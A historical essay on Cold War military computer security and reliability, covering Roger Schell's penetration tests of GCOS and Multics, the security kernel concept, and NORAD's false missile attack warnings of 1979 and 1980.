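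A missile destroyed by a false signal cannot be recovered, and nobody is on board to notice that a message looks odd. The code is the only proof that the order is genuine, so its owners have to guard it about as closely as a launch code. Few people can therefore hold it, and it may take longer to reach them. Frankel's rules would give the decision to the president or whoever had inherited his authority to launch. That person would have every reason to act quickly if a disloyal crew had fired the missile. If the president had ordered the launch, he would have to recognize his own mistake before the missile came down.

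## Break-ins to the Pentagon's command computers in the 1970s

A code that identifies who sent an order cannot confirm that the computer handling it is running the right program. In the 1960s, the company that wrote software for the SAGE air-defense network could not reliably tell versions of it apart. The Air Force officer who managed that software, and later helped break into the Pentagon's computers to test them, described the problem in *An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D* (Yost, 2012).

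### A test that would not run twice

Schell had successfully run a test on one version of the program and kept the punched cards that held the test data. A couple of months later he tried the cards on the next version, and the test did not run. He asked the contractor, the System Development Corporation, to load the earlier version. The test did not run on that either, although the company insisted it was the same program he had used before.

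The company lacked version control, the practice of keeping an exact copy of each version of a program and a record of every change. This is a safety fault because test results apply only to the version tested. If someone later changes the program without recording it, an old fault may return, or a new one may appear in a part that the engineers believe they have checked. It is also a security fault because a saboteur's change looks like any other undocumented change, and nobody can find it by comparing the program with the original if no copy was kept. SAGE programmers also built a separate program for each site, so a successful test at one site was weak evidence about the next.

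Schell locked a copy of the program in safes to which only he had the combination, and told the company to apply its updates to that copy. He also wanted every site to receive the same program, with local details stored separately as data. Supporting the individual sites made up roughly 30 percent of the contract, so a common program threatened a good deal of the company's income. An Air Defense Command officer who worked at the company's plant warned that a third of the programmers would quit and the nation would be at risk. Schell replied that he expected to save about a third. By his account, the project finished on schedule and under budget, and his procedures became a military standard. The company might have given a different account, but it would have had trouble explaining away the failed test.

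Even when operators know which program is running, that program may be unsafe. SAGE also directed BOMARC, an antiaircraft missile with a nuclear warhead. A report by a group of experts said that keys and switches kept the missile under human control, but Schell refused to sign it. The keys sent a signal to a computer instead of closing an electrical circuit to the missile. The computer gave the launch command, so a faulty or altered program might have given it regardless of what the officers did with their keys. The Air Force did not rebuild the system, but Schell got the report changed to describe the problem.

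The main protection was to have people with security clearances write all the software in guarded buildings. Schell told the report's supporters that inspecting the finished program could not replace this, because no matter how many people read the code, they could not be sure that it did its job and nothing else.

### Thirty-five computers for the commanders

*Evaluation of Vendor and Department of Defense Comments*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, 1980), dates the purchase of Honeywell computers for WWMCCS to October 15, 1971. The Defense Department bought 35 systems over two fiscal years for $55.9 million. Each headquarters had previously chosen its own machines and written its own programs. With standard computers, the commands could share software and eventually exchange data over a network, but they would also share any weakness in the standard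 software.

The department told the auditors that the computers supported nuclear planning, force deployment, unit readiness reports, aerospace surveillance and military airlift management. NORAD used the same family of computers. These machines held plans and carried information but did not fire missiles. An intruder could have stolen a war plan or changed the figures a commander relied on, but launching a missile would still have required a valid order and crews to act on it.

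Much of this information was secret, and the people who used the computers did not all have the same clearance. *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979), an article in the Air Force's professional journal, described two ways to deal with this. In what the military called dedicated mode, everyone who can use the computer has clearance for everything in it, and guards, fences and protected lines keep other people away, so the computer itself does not have to enforce security. In multilevel mode, people with different clearances use the computer at the same time, and its software has to prevent them from seeing information they are not cleared for.

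Dedicated mode is much safer against outsiders but is slow and expensive. A headquarters has to buy a separate computer for each level of secrecy, empty the machine's memory each time the level changes, or get high clearances for many people who do not otherwise need them. Clearing more people also raises the chance of clearing a spy. The commands therefore wanted multilevel mode, and salesmen and some Air Force officials assured them they could have it.

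### Penetration tests of GCOS

The Honeywell machines ran GCOS, an operating system that allocated the computer's memory and controlled which files each user could read. General Electric had developed GCOS before Honeywell took over its computer business, and the Air Force already had a General Electric machine running it in the Pentagon. The Air Staff, which worked with Secret material, wanted to share that machine with the office of the secretary of defense, which also handled Top Secret material.

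When Schell finished a doctorate at MIT in 1971, the Air Force assigned him to work on computer security. His professors had advised him to avoid the subject unless he wanted to be a student forever, because they thought the problem had no solution. He learned penetration testing from James Anderson, a consultant who was already examining the Pentagon machine.

The testers started as legitimate users with access to a small part of the system and tried to reach the rest. In every test Schell took part in, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. His article includes three tests of GCOS:

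| Owner of the computer | Reason for confidence | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Passwords, and the maker's advertising | GCOS left a copy of the passwords where a user could print it without a trace |
| An intelligence organization | Its own designers had repaired GCOS | The team got around the repairs and could reach classified information in other computers on the network |
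| A major command and control system | The contract required security | The flaws were too deep and complex to repair in practice |

The command and control system was almost certainly WWMCCS. Schell did not name it in 1979, but he later told Yost that his team had tested WWMCCS for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wrote that the computer was "not only insecure but insecurable."

The Defense Department later told GAO that Honeywell's machines differed considerably from General Electric's in their circuits and memory. Schell thought the new model was the same basic design with newer parts. The disagreement hardly matters for security, because new circuits would not by themselves correct mistakes in an operating system that had stayed much the same.

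The tests led the Pentagon to keep its Secret and Top Secret work on separate computers. When Top Secret users needed something from the Secret computer, someone carried it over on a tape, which was never returned. WWMCCS also gave up on multilevel operation for the time being. According to Schell, major Air Force sites then had to get security clearances for many more users and spend millions of dollars on extra equipment.

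### The Multics evaluation

Honeywell also sold Multics, a system with a much better reputation. Multics had grown out of a project at MIT to build a "computer utility," a machine that would serve many unrelated customers as a power company does. Its designers had to assume that some customers would be hostile, so they made security a basic requirement. Honeywell ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling companies they could trust Multics with their most sensitive data.

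Schell's office tested whether Multics was good enough for the Pentagon. Paul Karger, who worked for Schell, wrote most of the 1974 report. The team developed its methods on a Multics machine at an Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, then tried them on MIT's machine, which had more recent software. The team had an ordinary paid account at MIT. Honeywell knew about the test and expected the break-in to fail.

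The testers found mistakes in how programmers had implemented a good design. When a user asked for a file, Multics checked that he was entitled to it and then carried out the request, but he could change the request between the two steps. The programmers had created this gap with a shortcut to make the system faster. Multics stored its passwords in encrypted form, but the testers copied the list and broke the cipher. The system also kept a record of who had opened what, which showed the testers' activity until they edited it.

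The team then got into the manufacturer's master copy of the operating system and added a trap door, hidden instructions that skip the normal checks. The trap door was fewer than 10 instructions out of 100,000. Honeywell, the manufacturer, could not find it, even after learning that it existed and how it worked. Version control did not help, because the team had altered the official version. Honeywell distributed the trap door to every Multics site as part of the system.

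Honeywell's managers needed convincing, so Schell invited a vice president and his staff to an Air Force base near Boston, where Karger was connected to the MIT machine by telephone. Karger typed a command, and the computer printed the password of one of the visitors. The system administrator from MIT objected that the team could have found it on a discarded printout. Schell asked him to change his own password, write down the new one and hand it to the vice president. After the administrator did so, Karger used the computer to print the new password as well.

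Critics told Schell that the break-ins were theater, not science, and he did not really deny it. But they led Honeywell to agree to pay half the cost of improving Multics. The company had already promised to share the cost if the Air Force could show a break-in.

### Why patches could not settle the question

Honeywell brought out a new Multics computer that corrected every flaw the team had reported. The testers broke into it too, at the company's plant in Phoenix, through a flaw that the corrections had created.

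Schell concluded that no amount of testing and patching could show that a system was secure. New testers usually found new holes, even after an earlier team had found all it could. Repairs were likely to contain mistakes because they involved the same difficult design problems as the original system. The defender also had to find every hole, while an attacker needed only one. When testers failed to break in, this therefore showed only that one group had not found a way, much as a fault tree for Minuteman could include only the failures analysts had thought of.

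Testers cannot try every possible input either. Schell wrote that the sun would burn out before they finished. For example, a program that takes 100 yes-or-no answers can receive 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that tested a billion combinations every second would need about 40 trillion years, thousands of times longer than the sun will last.

Deliberate flaws are even harder to find, because a trap door may do nothing until its author sends the right signal. Anderson had worked on a project at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas where the team kept fixing what it thought was the last bug and then finding another. Schell heard that the testers finally installed a trap door to show their sponsors that further testing was pointless.

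These are strong reasons not to rely on penetration tests as proof that a system is secure, but the tests were still useful because one successful break-in is enough to disprove a claim of security. The tests stopped the Pentagon from mixing its Secret and Top Secret files on a machine that could not keep them apart.

### The security kernel

In 1972 Schell suggested making most of the software irrelevant to security. A small program called a security kernel, with some supporting hardware, would control every part of the computer that stored information. All other programs, including the rest of the operating system, could get access only through the kernel.

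The kernel had to handle every request, be impossible for other programs to alter, and be small enough for people to check completely.

If an officer with a Secret clearance runs a program that tries to open a Top Secret file, the kernel compares his clearance with the file's classification and blocks access. This check is not enough when an officer with a Top Secret clearance runs a Trojan horse, a useful program that a spy has secretly altered. The officer is entitled to read Top Secret files, so the check would let the program open one, and the program could then copy the contents into a Secret file for the spy to collect. The kernel prevents this with a second rule, that information may not move from a higher level to a lower one. This rule blocks the copy even if nobody has discovered that the program is a Trojan horse.

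Information can also leak through file locks. In an ordinary operating system, a program may lock a file while reading it so that no one can change it partway through. If a Top Secret program locks a Secret file, a Secret program can detect the lock, so the Top Secret program could send it a message by locking the file for a 1 and leaving it unlocked for a 0. Researchers at MIT solved this with counters that let a program check whether a file had changed during a read, without leaving any sign of the read.

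Many specialists doubted that anyone could build a kernel. At a workshop in Princeton, some compared the idea to perpetual motion, and others thought Schell had merely described an operating system under a new name. An Air Force panel eventually recommended the idea, mostly because nobody had a better suggestion, Schell told Yost. The first step was to be a mathematical model of the rules, with a proof that no program could break them.

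A working prototype of the kernel answered some of the doubts in 1974. It ran on a small commercial computer and had about 1,000 instructions, roughly a hundredth the size of the Multics operating system. A tiger team failed to break into it, but by Schell's own reasoning that was weak evidence of its security. It mattered more that a few people could read and check the whole kernel. The mathematical proof still covered only the model, and the engineers relied mainly on careful work and testing to show that the program matched it.

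Speed was another worry, because Honeywell's engineers had estimated that checking classifications would make Multics jobs take four times as long. The company added the checks, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid the other half of the cost. Schell then reported a slowdown of less than 1 percent. In 2012 he remembered the new version as slightly faster, because the programmers had also tidied up the code. The Pentagon installed this version, which followed the kernel's rules but did not have a true kernel. The checks were scattered through a large operating system, so nobody could verify them all.

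The Air Force ordered an end to the program in August 1976, before it had built a full kernel for Multics. The program had completed about $8 million of work and needed another $10 million over four years. Schell blamed officials in the Pentagon's research and engineering office who believed a secure multilevel system would not be useful even if it worked. The Air Force also objected to paying for something the Army and Navy needed just as much. GAO's *Multilevel Computer Security Requirements of the World Wide Military Command and Control* (1978) found that WWMCCS officials, whose computers had this problem, had not endorsed or supported the Air Force's work.

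### SAC's message network

The kernel survived in SATIN IV, later called SACDIN, a message network that SAC was planning for its missile force. SAC also wanted to retarget its Minuteman missiles quickly, which meant sending target data electronically. Faster retargeting would have given commanders some of the flexibility that the 1961 design lacked.

A leaked list of targets would be valuable to an enemy, but the main danger here was a false message. By altering the list, an enemy could send the missiles to empty land or a friendly city. Schell warned SAC's commander that the program was at serious risk. SAC's staff replied that the contractors had taken care of security, but the commander apparently disagreed, and SAC asked for a kernel.

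Keeping data accurate needed a different rule from keeping it secret. Kenneth Biba, a researcher, worked out such a rule for SAC. The kernel ranks data and programs by how far people can trust them, and information may move from a more trusted level to a less trusted one, but not the other way. For example, a program that prints routine reports could read the target list but not write to it, so an enemy who tampered with the program still could not use it to change the targets.

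The kernel would not protect against a mistake by someone authorized to change the targets, nor would it keep the network running during an attack. If a fault made the kernel reject a genuine message, the crews might not receive new targets when they needed them, which is another instance of the always/never problem.

Schell's office wrote the requirement for a kernel into the invitation for bids. Schell told Yost that the computer companies, with IBM among the loudest, protested that nobody could build such a thing, and that the Air Force withdrew the invitation. He offered to demonstrate that the 1974 prototype already did what the Air Force was asking for, but nobody wanted to see the demonstration. Still, the prototype was a laboratory machine, and a bidder could reasonably worry about promising to turn it into a military product by a fixed date.

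Officials then told Schell to remove every mention of a security kernel from the document. His office had typed it on a computer, which was unusual at the time, so he could replace the phrase throughout with something like "access isolation mechanism." He left the definitions and requirements unchanged. The reviewers searched for the forbidden words, found none and approved the document. The companies had already won their protest and could not easily repeat it.

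Schell recalled that IBM won the contract, hired Biba to lead the security work and built the kernel. He believed the result would have earned A1, the highest rating in the standards the government later published for secure computers. However, he had promoted the system himself, and he had moved to another post before the Air Force received it. Schell said he saw the network still running in a Minuteman launch control center around 2000.

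### A warning without a known victim

Schell wrote his 1979 article after the Air Force closed his program. It opens with an imaginary KGB officer telling his colleagues that they can now read almost any American defense secret by breaking into computers. The officer explains that the Americans know about the weakness but will not fix it until they have proof that someone is using it. In the subtitle, Schell asks whether computer security is the "Achilles' heel" of the Air Force.

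Officials who opposed the program asked Schell for examples of enemy agents caught breaking in, but he had no real KGB break-in to report. He replied that the Germans in the Second World War had also seen no proof that the British were reading messages sent with the German Enigma cipher machine. The Germans were puzzled that the Allies knew where their submarines were, but they kept trusting the machine until they lost the war.

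The comparison shows that a lack of known break-ins can be misleading, but there would also be none known if nobody had broken in. The penetration tests are better evidence that break-ins could have gone unnoticed. The testers printed passwords without leaving a trace and erased the record of their own visits, so the owners would probably not have known if a real spy had done the same. If, for illustration, each break-in had a one-in-ten chance of discovery, five break-ins would all go unnoticed 59 percent of the time.

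The testers began with permission to use the computers, so the tests did not show how easily a foreign agent could have gained access. Schell thought getting access was a small obstacle. Some military computers accepted calls over commercial telephone lines, and others ran jobs without checking who had submitted them. An attacker could also practice on a similar commercial machine. But WWMCCS sites had responded to the tests by clearing their users and protecting their lines, which must have made an outsider's task harder. A cleared user working for the Soviet Union would still have found few barriers inside.

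Schell had an interest in the outcome, because he had proposed the kernel and wanted the Air Force to resume paying for it. But his evidence that the computers were weak is very good. He offered no direct evidence that the Soviets had exploited the weaknesses, but he was right that the Air Force should not have waited for it, because the computers needed protection before the first attack.

### Honeywell and the Pentagon answer the auditors

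In December 1979, GAO recommended that Congress consider withholding money from the WWMCCS computer program. The auditors mainly objected that the computers were unreliable and unsuited to a crisis, but they also criticized the lack of multilevel security. The House Appropriations Committee had reached a similar view of the computers that September. It cut several requests for funds and told the Defense Department to plan a replacement, though not a "gold-plated" one.

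Honeywell largely accepted the criticism, but wrote to the auditors that the problems came from how the government had defined its needs and set up the equipment. It agreed that multilevel security was essential, and that neither the Defense Department nor the National Security Agency had yet certified any system as secure or developed a method for doing so. It also said that the military version of GCOS was more than five years behind its current software, and offered to modify the computers in place. GAO pointed out that this would amount to giving Honeywell another contract without competition.

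The Defense Department called GAO's report inaccurate and misleading. It said commanders considered the new network linking the computers a major success, and quoted users who had found it valuable in exercises. GAO responded by citing the department's own survey, based on 272 interviews, in which users did not consider the computers adequate for a crisis. Users in the same survey also thought late and incomplete reports from the field were a bigger problem than the machines, which partly supported the department's position.

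The two sides also disagreed about how to measure reliability. The department cited figures showing that the network's parts were available well over 90 percent of the time. GAO replied that a message might depend on many parts at once. If each of seven parts at a site works 99 percent of the time, all seven work together about 93 percent of the time. For 42 parts at six sites, the figure falls to 66 percent. A message between two sites would not need all 42 parts, so the 66 percent figure is too pessimistic for most uses. But in a 1977 exercise, 67 percent of successful sessions at four commands ended in a breakdown. The department answered that a user might complete hundreds of transactions before a breakdown, and that later exercises had gone better.

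During the crisis in Guyana in November 1978, a power failure cut off the Joint Chiefs' crisis team from a conference on the network. When the team tried to sign on again, the computer rejected the attempt because it still listed the team as present. The team was out of contact for more than an hour. Like the Minuteman silos that stored an old launch vote, the computer had kept an outdated record that its users could not quickly clear.

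The department told GAO that multilevel operation had never been an objective of the network, but GAO cited a 1971 memorandum in which the Joint Chiefs had listed it as a requirement. The department also said there was "reason to believe that the system is secure," and that it had judged the risk acceptable. Its commands used the network every day for information up to Top Secret. This position was defensible if everyone on the network had a Top Secret clearance, but in that case the computers were not providing the separation that the commands had originally wanted.

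Two important users would not accept that risk. The Defense Intelligence Agency said it would not use the network without multilevel security. SAC had planned to connect a main computer in 1980, but its officials decided against it because that computer processed the country's nuclear war plan.

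## NORAD's false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980

A warning computer can mislead its users even if nobody has broken into it. In the moonrise warning of October 1960, which officers soon recognized as false, the Greenland radar had detected a real object, the moon. The false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 came from NORAD's own computers and were harder to explain, because no sensor had detected anything.

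NORAD's computer system, 427M, had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). One part analyzed missile warnings, another tracked satellites, and a third handled all incoming and outgoing messages. The false warning in 1979 began in the part that analyzed missile data, and the false warnings in 1980 began in the message equipment.

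### How officers checked a warning

Four command posts judged each warning together: NORAD, SAC, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate center at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. According to Hart and Goldwater, infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, sent their data directly to all four posts. The other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD, which analyzed everything and passed on the results. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's results with the direct data from the satellites and Pave Paws. This comparison was the main protection against a fault in NORAD's computers.

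Officers had plenty of practice with odd sensor readings. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up natural sources of heat that looked like missile engines. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that the command posts held over 18 months:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
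| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |

The posts held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, and discussed a possible threat about twice a week. They went on to the next level, a threat assessment conference, only four times.

Real objects triggered two of those four conferences. On October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo picked up a falling rocket body and reported it as a missile launch. On March 15, 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training, and the range of possible paths for one of them appeared to include the United States.

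The other two conferences resulted from faults at NORAD. NORAD officials told the senators that the command's computers or communications sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but they had kept no records of this before June 1980. Such faults caused a tiny share of the alarms but half of the serious ones. Officers had practiced on strange sensor readings thousands of times but had little practice recognizing a faulty computer.

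### Simulated missiles on live screens

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon simultaneously showed a massive Soviet attack. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, NORAD alerted its interceptor forces and ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, but without the president or the secretary of defense on board.

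The missile warnings came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. According to press reports based on Pentagon briefings, a NORAD employee had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Borning repeats a version of this, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* attributes the warnings to a test disk. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. By its account, technicians were using the software to test the 427M computers, and the simulated attack somehow passed from the test into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the failure. In March 1980, his command still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

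The two explanations call for different repairs. If a clerk picks up the wrong tape, as happened with the broadcast alert in 1971, the repair is better labels and a second person to check. If test data can enter a live system by a route that nobody understands, the only dependable repair is to test on a separate computer. NORAD had already recommended one, but its request had failed for lack of funds.

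The warning was also convincing, because designers try to make a simulation resemble a real attack and all the command posts were seeing the same thing. Officers had to check the sensors, which had detected no launches. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they found and corrected the error in three minutes, while Borning says the whole alert lasted six.

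The alarm may have nearly reached President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later told his colleague Robert Gates about a telephone call he received at three in the morning, and Gates included the story in his memoirs. Brzezinski's military assistant told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

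The National Security Archive dates this call to November 9, 1979, but *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) dates it to June 3, 1980. Gates wrote that someone had loaded exercise tapes, which points to November. But the June warning began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the fault behind it produced numbers made up largely of 2s and 0s, like 2,200. Gates was retelling another man's memory and may have combined the two events.

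Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter on November 14 that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger." He was especially concerned by press reports that top American leaders had not heard about it at the time. The United States called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" in its reply and insisted that its forces were under reliable control.

### Zeros that became twos

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The designers had given these messages the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. This let the posts practice receiving the message they would need in a war, but only a few digits distinguished a line test from a report of a nuclear attack.

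A multiplexer put NORAD's results into message form and sent them out. In 1980 a 46-cent integrated circuit in this equipment began to fail and changed some of the zeros to 2s, so a missile count of 000 could become 002 or 200. The errors were random, so the command posts received different numbers. Borning notes that the messages had none of the standard checks for errors. NORAD's staff also could not see what the other posts were receiving, because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

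The first sign of trouble came on May 28, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the display at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. The numbers disappeared within seconds, and nobody called a conference. The much longer alarm of June 3 appears in NORAD's talking points from that July and in a memorandum that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent to Carter. Together with the senators' report, they give roughly this sequence, in Washington time:

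| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD says that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | SAC's display clears; the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
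| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD gives its formal answer that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Officers had three reasons to doubt the 1980 warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the command posts were seeing different numbers, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack. In November 1979, the screens had agreed and the attack had looked realistic, so officers had only the first of these reasons for doubt.

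According to a Pentagon statement read into the record of the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems* (1981), officers recognized the false indication within two or three minutes. This is consistent with NORAD's chronology. Borning writes that the alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds, but that seems to be how long officers took to recognize the error, since ending the alert took about half an hour.

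Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference also triggered protective measures, including preparations to launch the Pacific Command's aircraft in Hawaii. The officer apparently had no simpler way to tell every post to ignore a broken display. The aircraft took off at least ten minutes after NORAD had judged the warning false, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

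About 100 B-52 crews started their engines, missile crews went to a higher state of alert, and the emergency command aircraft near Washington taxied into position. The senators considered SAC's order to the bombers prudent. The bombers would have had only a few minutes to escape a real attack, and their crews could shut down the engines again. Ordering an attack would have required many more decisions.

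### The fault returns

NORAD kept its computers in the same arrangement after June 3, hoping that the error would recur and help engineers find its source. It recurred on the afternoon of June 6. SAC's display showed about 2,000 land-based missiles, and SAC sent its crews to start their engines again.

By the second alarm, everyone involved had good reason to suspect the equipment. SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon had kept a voice line open since the first. NORAD rejected the new warning within four minutes, but SAC continued its alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended. SAC could argue that a known fault did not rule out a real attack. The greater mistake was to test for the fault on the lines that commanders needed for real warnings. NORAD switched to its backup computer only after this second alarm.

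GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on June 6. This is probably a mistake, because the senators list only four and NORAD's chronology records only a missile display conference that day.

Investigators then focused on the suspect circuit. Four separate analyses found that tarnish on its pins had not caused the failure, and the equipment contractor concluded that the circuit itself was faulty. The Pentagon said only that there was a "high probability" of this. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

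The displayed numbers also leave some doubt about the usual account. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong digit turns a zero into a two. But the 9,000 missiles shown on May 28 and the six on the Pentagon's display on June 6 would each require two wrong digits, because 9 is 1001 and 6 is 0110. A failing circuit might have produced these as well, but its errors must then have been more varied than that account suggests.

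### What NORAD changed

Replacing the circuit would have removed one possible cause of false warnings. NORAD also changed the features of the system that had turned a small fault into a reported attack:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Test data could enter the live warning system | A separate test center in Colorado Springs, which GAO says cost $16 million |
| Line checks looked like attack reports | A new format that contained no missile counts |
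| NORAD could not see its outgoing messages | A display of those messages, and an alarm when a real warning went out |
| Errors could enter a message unnoticed | Programs that compared the outgoing message with the original, and mathematical checks |
| SAC alerted its crews at any sign of attack | An instruction to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first, under most conditions |

One of the mathematical checks was a parity bit, an extra digit that makes the number of 1s in a group even. If an error changes 0000 to 0010, the number of 1s becomes odd, and the receiver can reject the message. The check misses a change from 0000 to 0110 because the number of 1s is still even, so NORAD added a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed number under special rules, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects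 the message if the remainder is different.

Neither check can catch an error that enters the message before the check is calculated, because the check will then match the wrong message. The Pentagon said the failed circuit was on the board that connected the multiplexer's small computer to the communications line. A useful check therefore had to be calculated before the message reached that board and verified at the receiving post.

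These repairs did not depend on knowing exactly why the circuit had failed. Even if another part put a 2 in a line check, the message would no longer include a count of incoming missiles. During the repairs, the Air Force inspected more than 3,000 wires in over 400 circuits and found errors to correct.

Some of the changes made a true warning slower or more complicated to send. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning, so one person could stop a false message but could also delay a true one. SAC's duty officer had to compare displays before sending crews to their bombers. Both changes were reasonable after June 1980, but they shifted the always/never balance toward "never." Brown approved the return of 427M to normal operation on November 6, five months after the second alarm.

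### The auditors and the 427M computers

GAO had been criticizing 427M since 1978. The Joint Chiefs had told NORAD to use the standard WWMCCS computers over NORAD's objections. Those machines were not designed to process data as it arrived, which is the main task of a warning computer. NORAD postponed 49 missile warning requirements for lack of computer capacity and tracked most objects in space with less accurate methods than it had planned. It also spent nearly $3 million a year making the standard software work.

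Divided management added to the system's problems, with eight contractors working under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The system was due in 1976, but GAO did not expect it to reach its first full operating standard until November 1981. It had also cost $80 million to $100 million more than planned. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, after the auditors had warned about its problems and two months before the false attack appeared on NORAD's screens.

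The auditors blamed the false warnings on poor procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages, not on the old computers. A faster computer could have sent the wrong digits just as easily. GAO also found no evidence that federal purchasing rules had caused either the false warnings or the delays in 427M, although the senators suspected that the rules had contributed to NORAD's difficulties by delaying new equipment. The clearest link between the system's poor management and the false warnings is the refusal to pay for a separate test computer.

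In May 1981, GAO's acting head, Milton Socolar, told a House subcommittee that the situation at NORAD was "very close to critical." The Christian Science Monitor's *Home-front shield needs replacing, Congress told* also reports that NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, defended the system in reply and pointed to the improvements since the false alarms. But a House Government Operations Committee report the following March called the warning system dangerously obsolete, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'*.

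In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO's next head, Bowsher (1985), told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the earlier false warnings. He reported some progress. NORAD could now send warnings around 427M if its message equipment failed, and the system was about to get a power supply that would keep it running through a blackout. Until then, a commercial power failure could leave the computers down for five or six minutes.

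But false events had not stopped, and the main computers were still in use. NORAD's computers also processed data differently from those at the other command posts, so they could produce different assessments from the same information. The Air Force recognized this in 1980 but resolved only about half of the differences by 1985. In June 1980, officers had treated disagreement between the screens as a sign of a fault, but because of these differences, the screens might also disagree during a real attack.

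The Defense Department had promised the replacement computers by 1987, but GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) gives a new date of 1989 to 1992. In the meantime, many software changes took 18 to 24 months, and NORAD was making its own spare parts for some machines because the manufacturer no longer sold them. The slow software changes were a safety problem because a known fault could remain while programmers worked out how a correction would affect everything connected to it.

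The Air Force also seemed ready to repeat its 1979 decision. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1988) found that the Air Force planned to accept a new communications unit, on which it had spent about $72 million, even though serious defects made it impossible to install in Cheyenne Mountain. The contractor would correct them later at no extra charge. By the time of GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989), five programs to modernize the warning system had been under way for almost eight years, and none had its first phase in operation. The Air Force expected to need at least another $535 million and five more years.

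### Did the system work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly." The electronics had produced false information, but people had recognized the error and prevented anything irreversible. Brown warned Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but he saw "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken."

The senators did note "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June 3 data were wrong, and they asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. A checklist helps people act quickly under pressure, but no checklist can cover every combination of events. The senators also recommended keeping the jobs of judging an attack and responding to it separate, so that officers under great strain would not have to do both at once.

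Borning shared the senators' confidence about June 1980 but worried that American and Soviet forces could react to each other. If Soviet officers had detected the bombers' preparations, they might have raised their own alert, which American sensors could then have detected. Pentagon officials said they had seen no such reaction in June. But Assistant Defense Secretary Thomas Ross replied "I'm going to duck that question" when reporters asked whether another false alarm could start a chain of alerts.

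The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of this kind of failure in the early 1980s. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that a failure in one quickly affects the others, people may not have time to understand what is happening. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because he thought such systems would inevitably produce them, even when everyone tried to be careful.

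Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied this idea to NORAD. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false warnings showed deeper problems in the design of the command system, and that officials avoided these problems by blaming a cheap circuit or a person with the wrong tape. Events in 1980 support his argument. In March, Hartinger wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November warning. Less than three months later, his command sent false warnings again, for a different reason.

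Sagan also pointed out that the same errors might have been more dangerous at another time, such as during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Wright gives a figure of 50 to 60 Soviet tests a year. If they came at random, the chance of one during a particular half-hour alert would be about one in 300, and most tests would not have looked like an attack on the United States. During a crisis, however, tests, alerts and military movements do not come at random.

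Borning gives an example from November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. Together, the reports looked like preparations for war, and General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that they might set off NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

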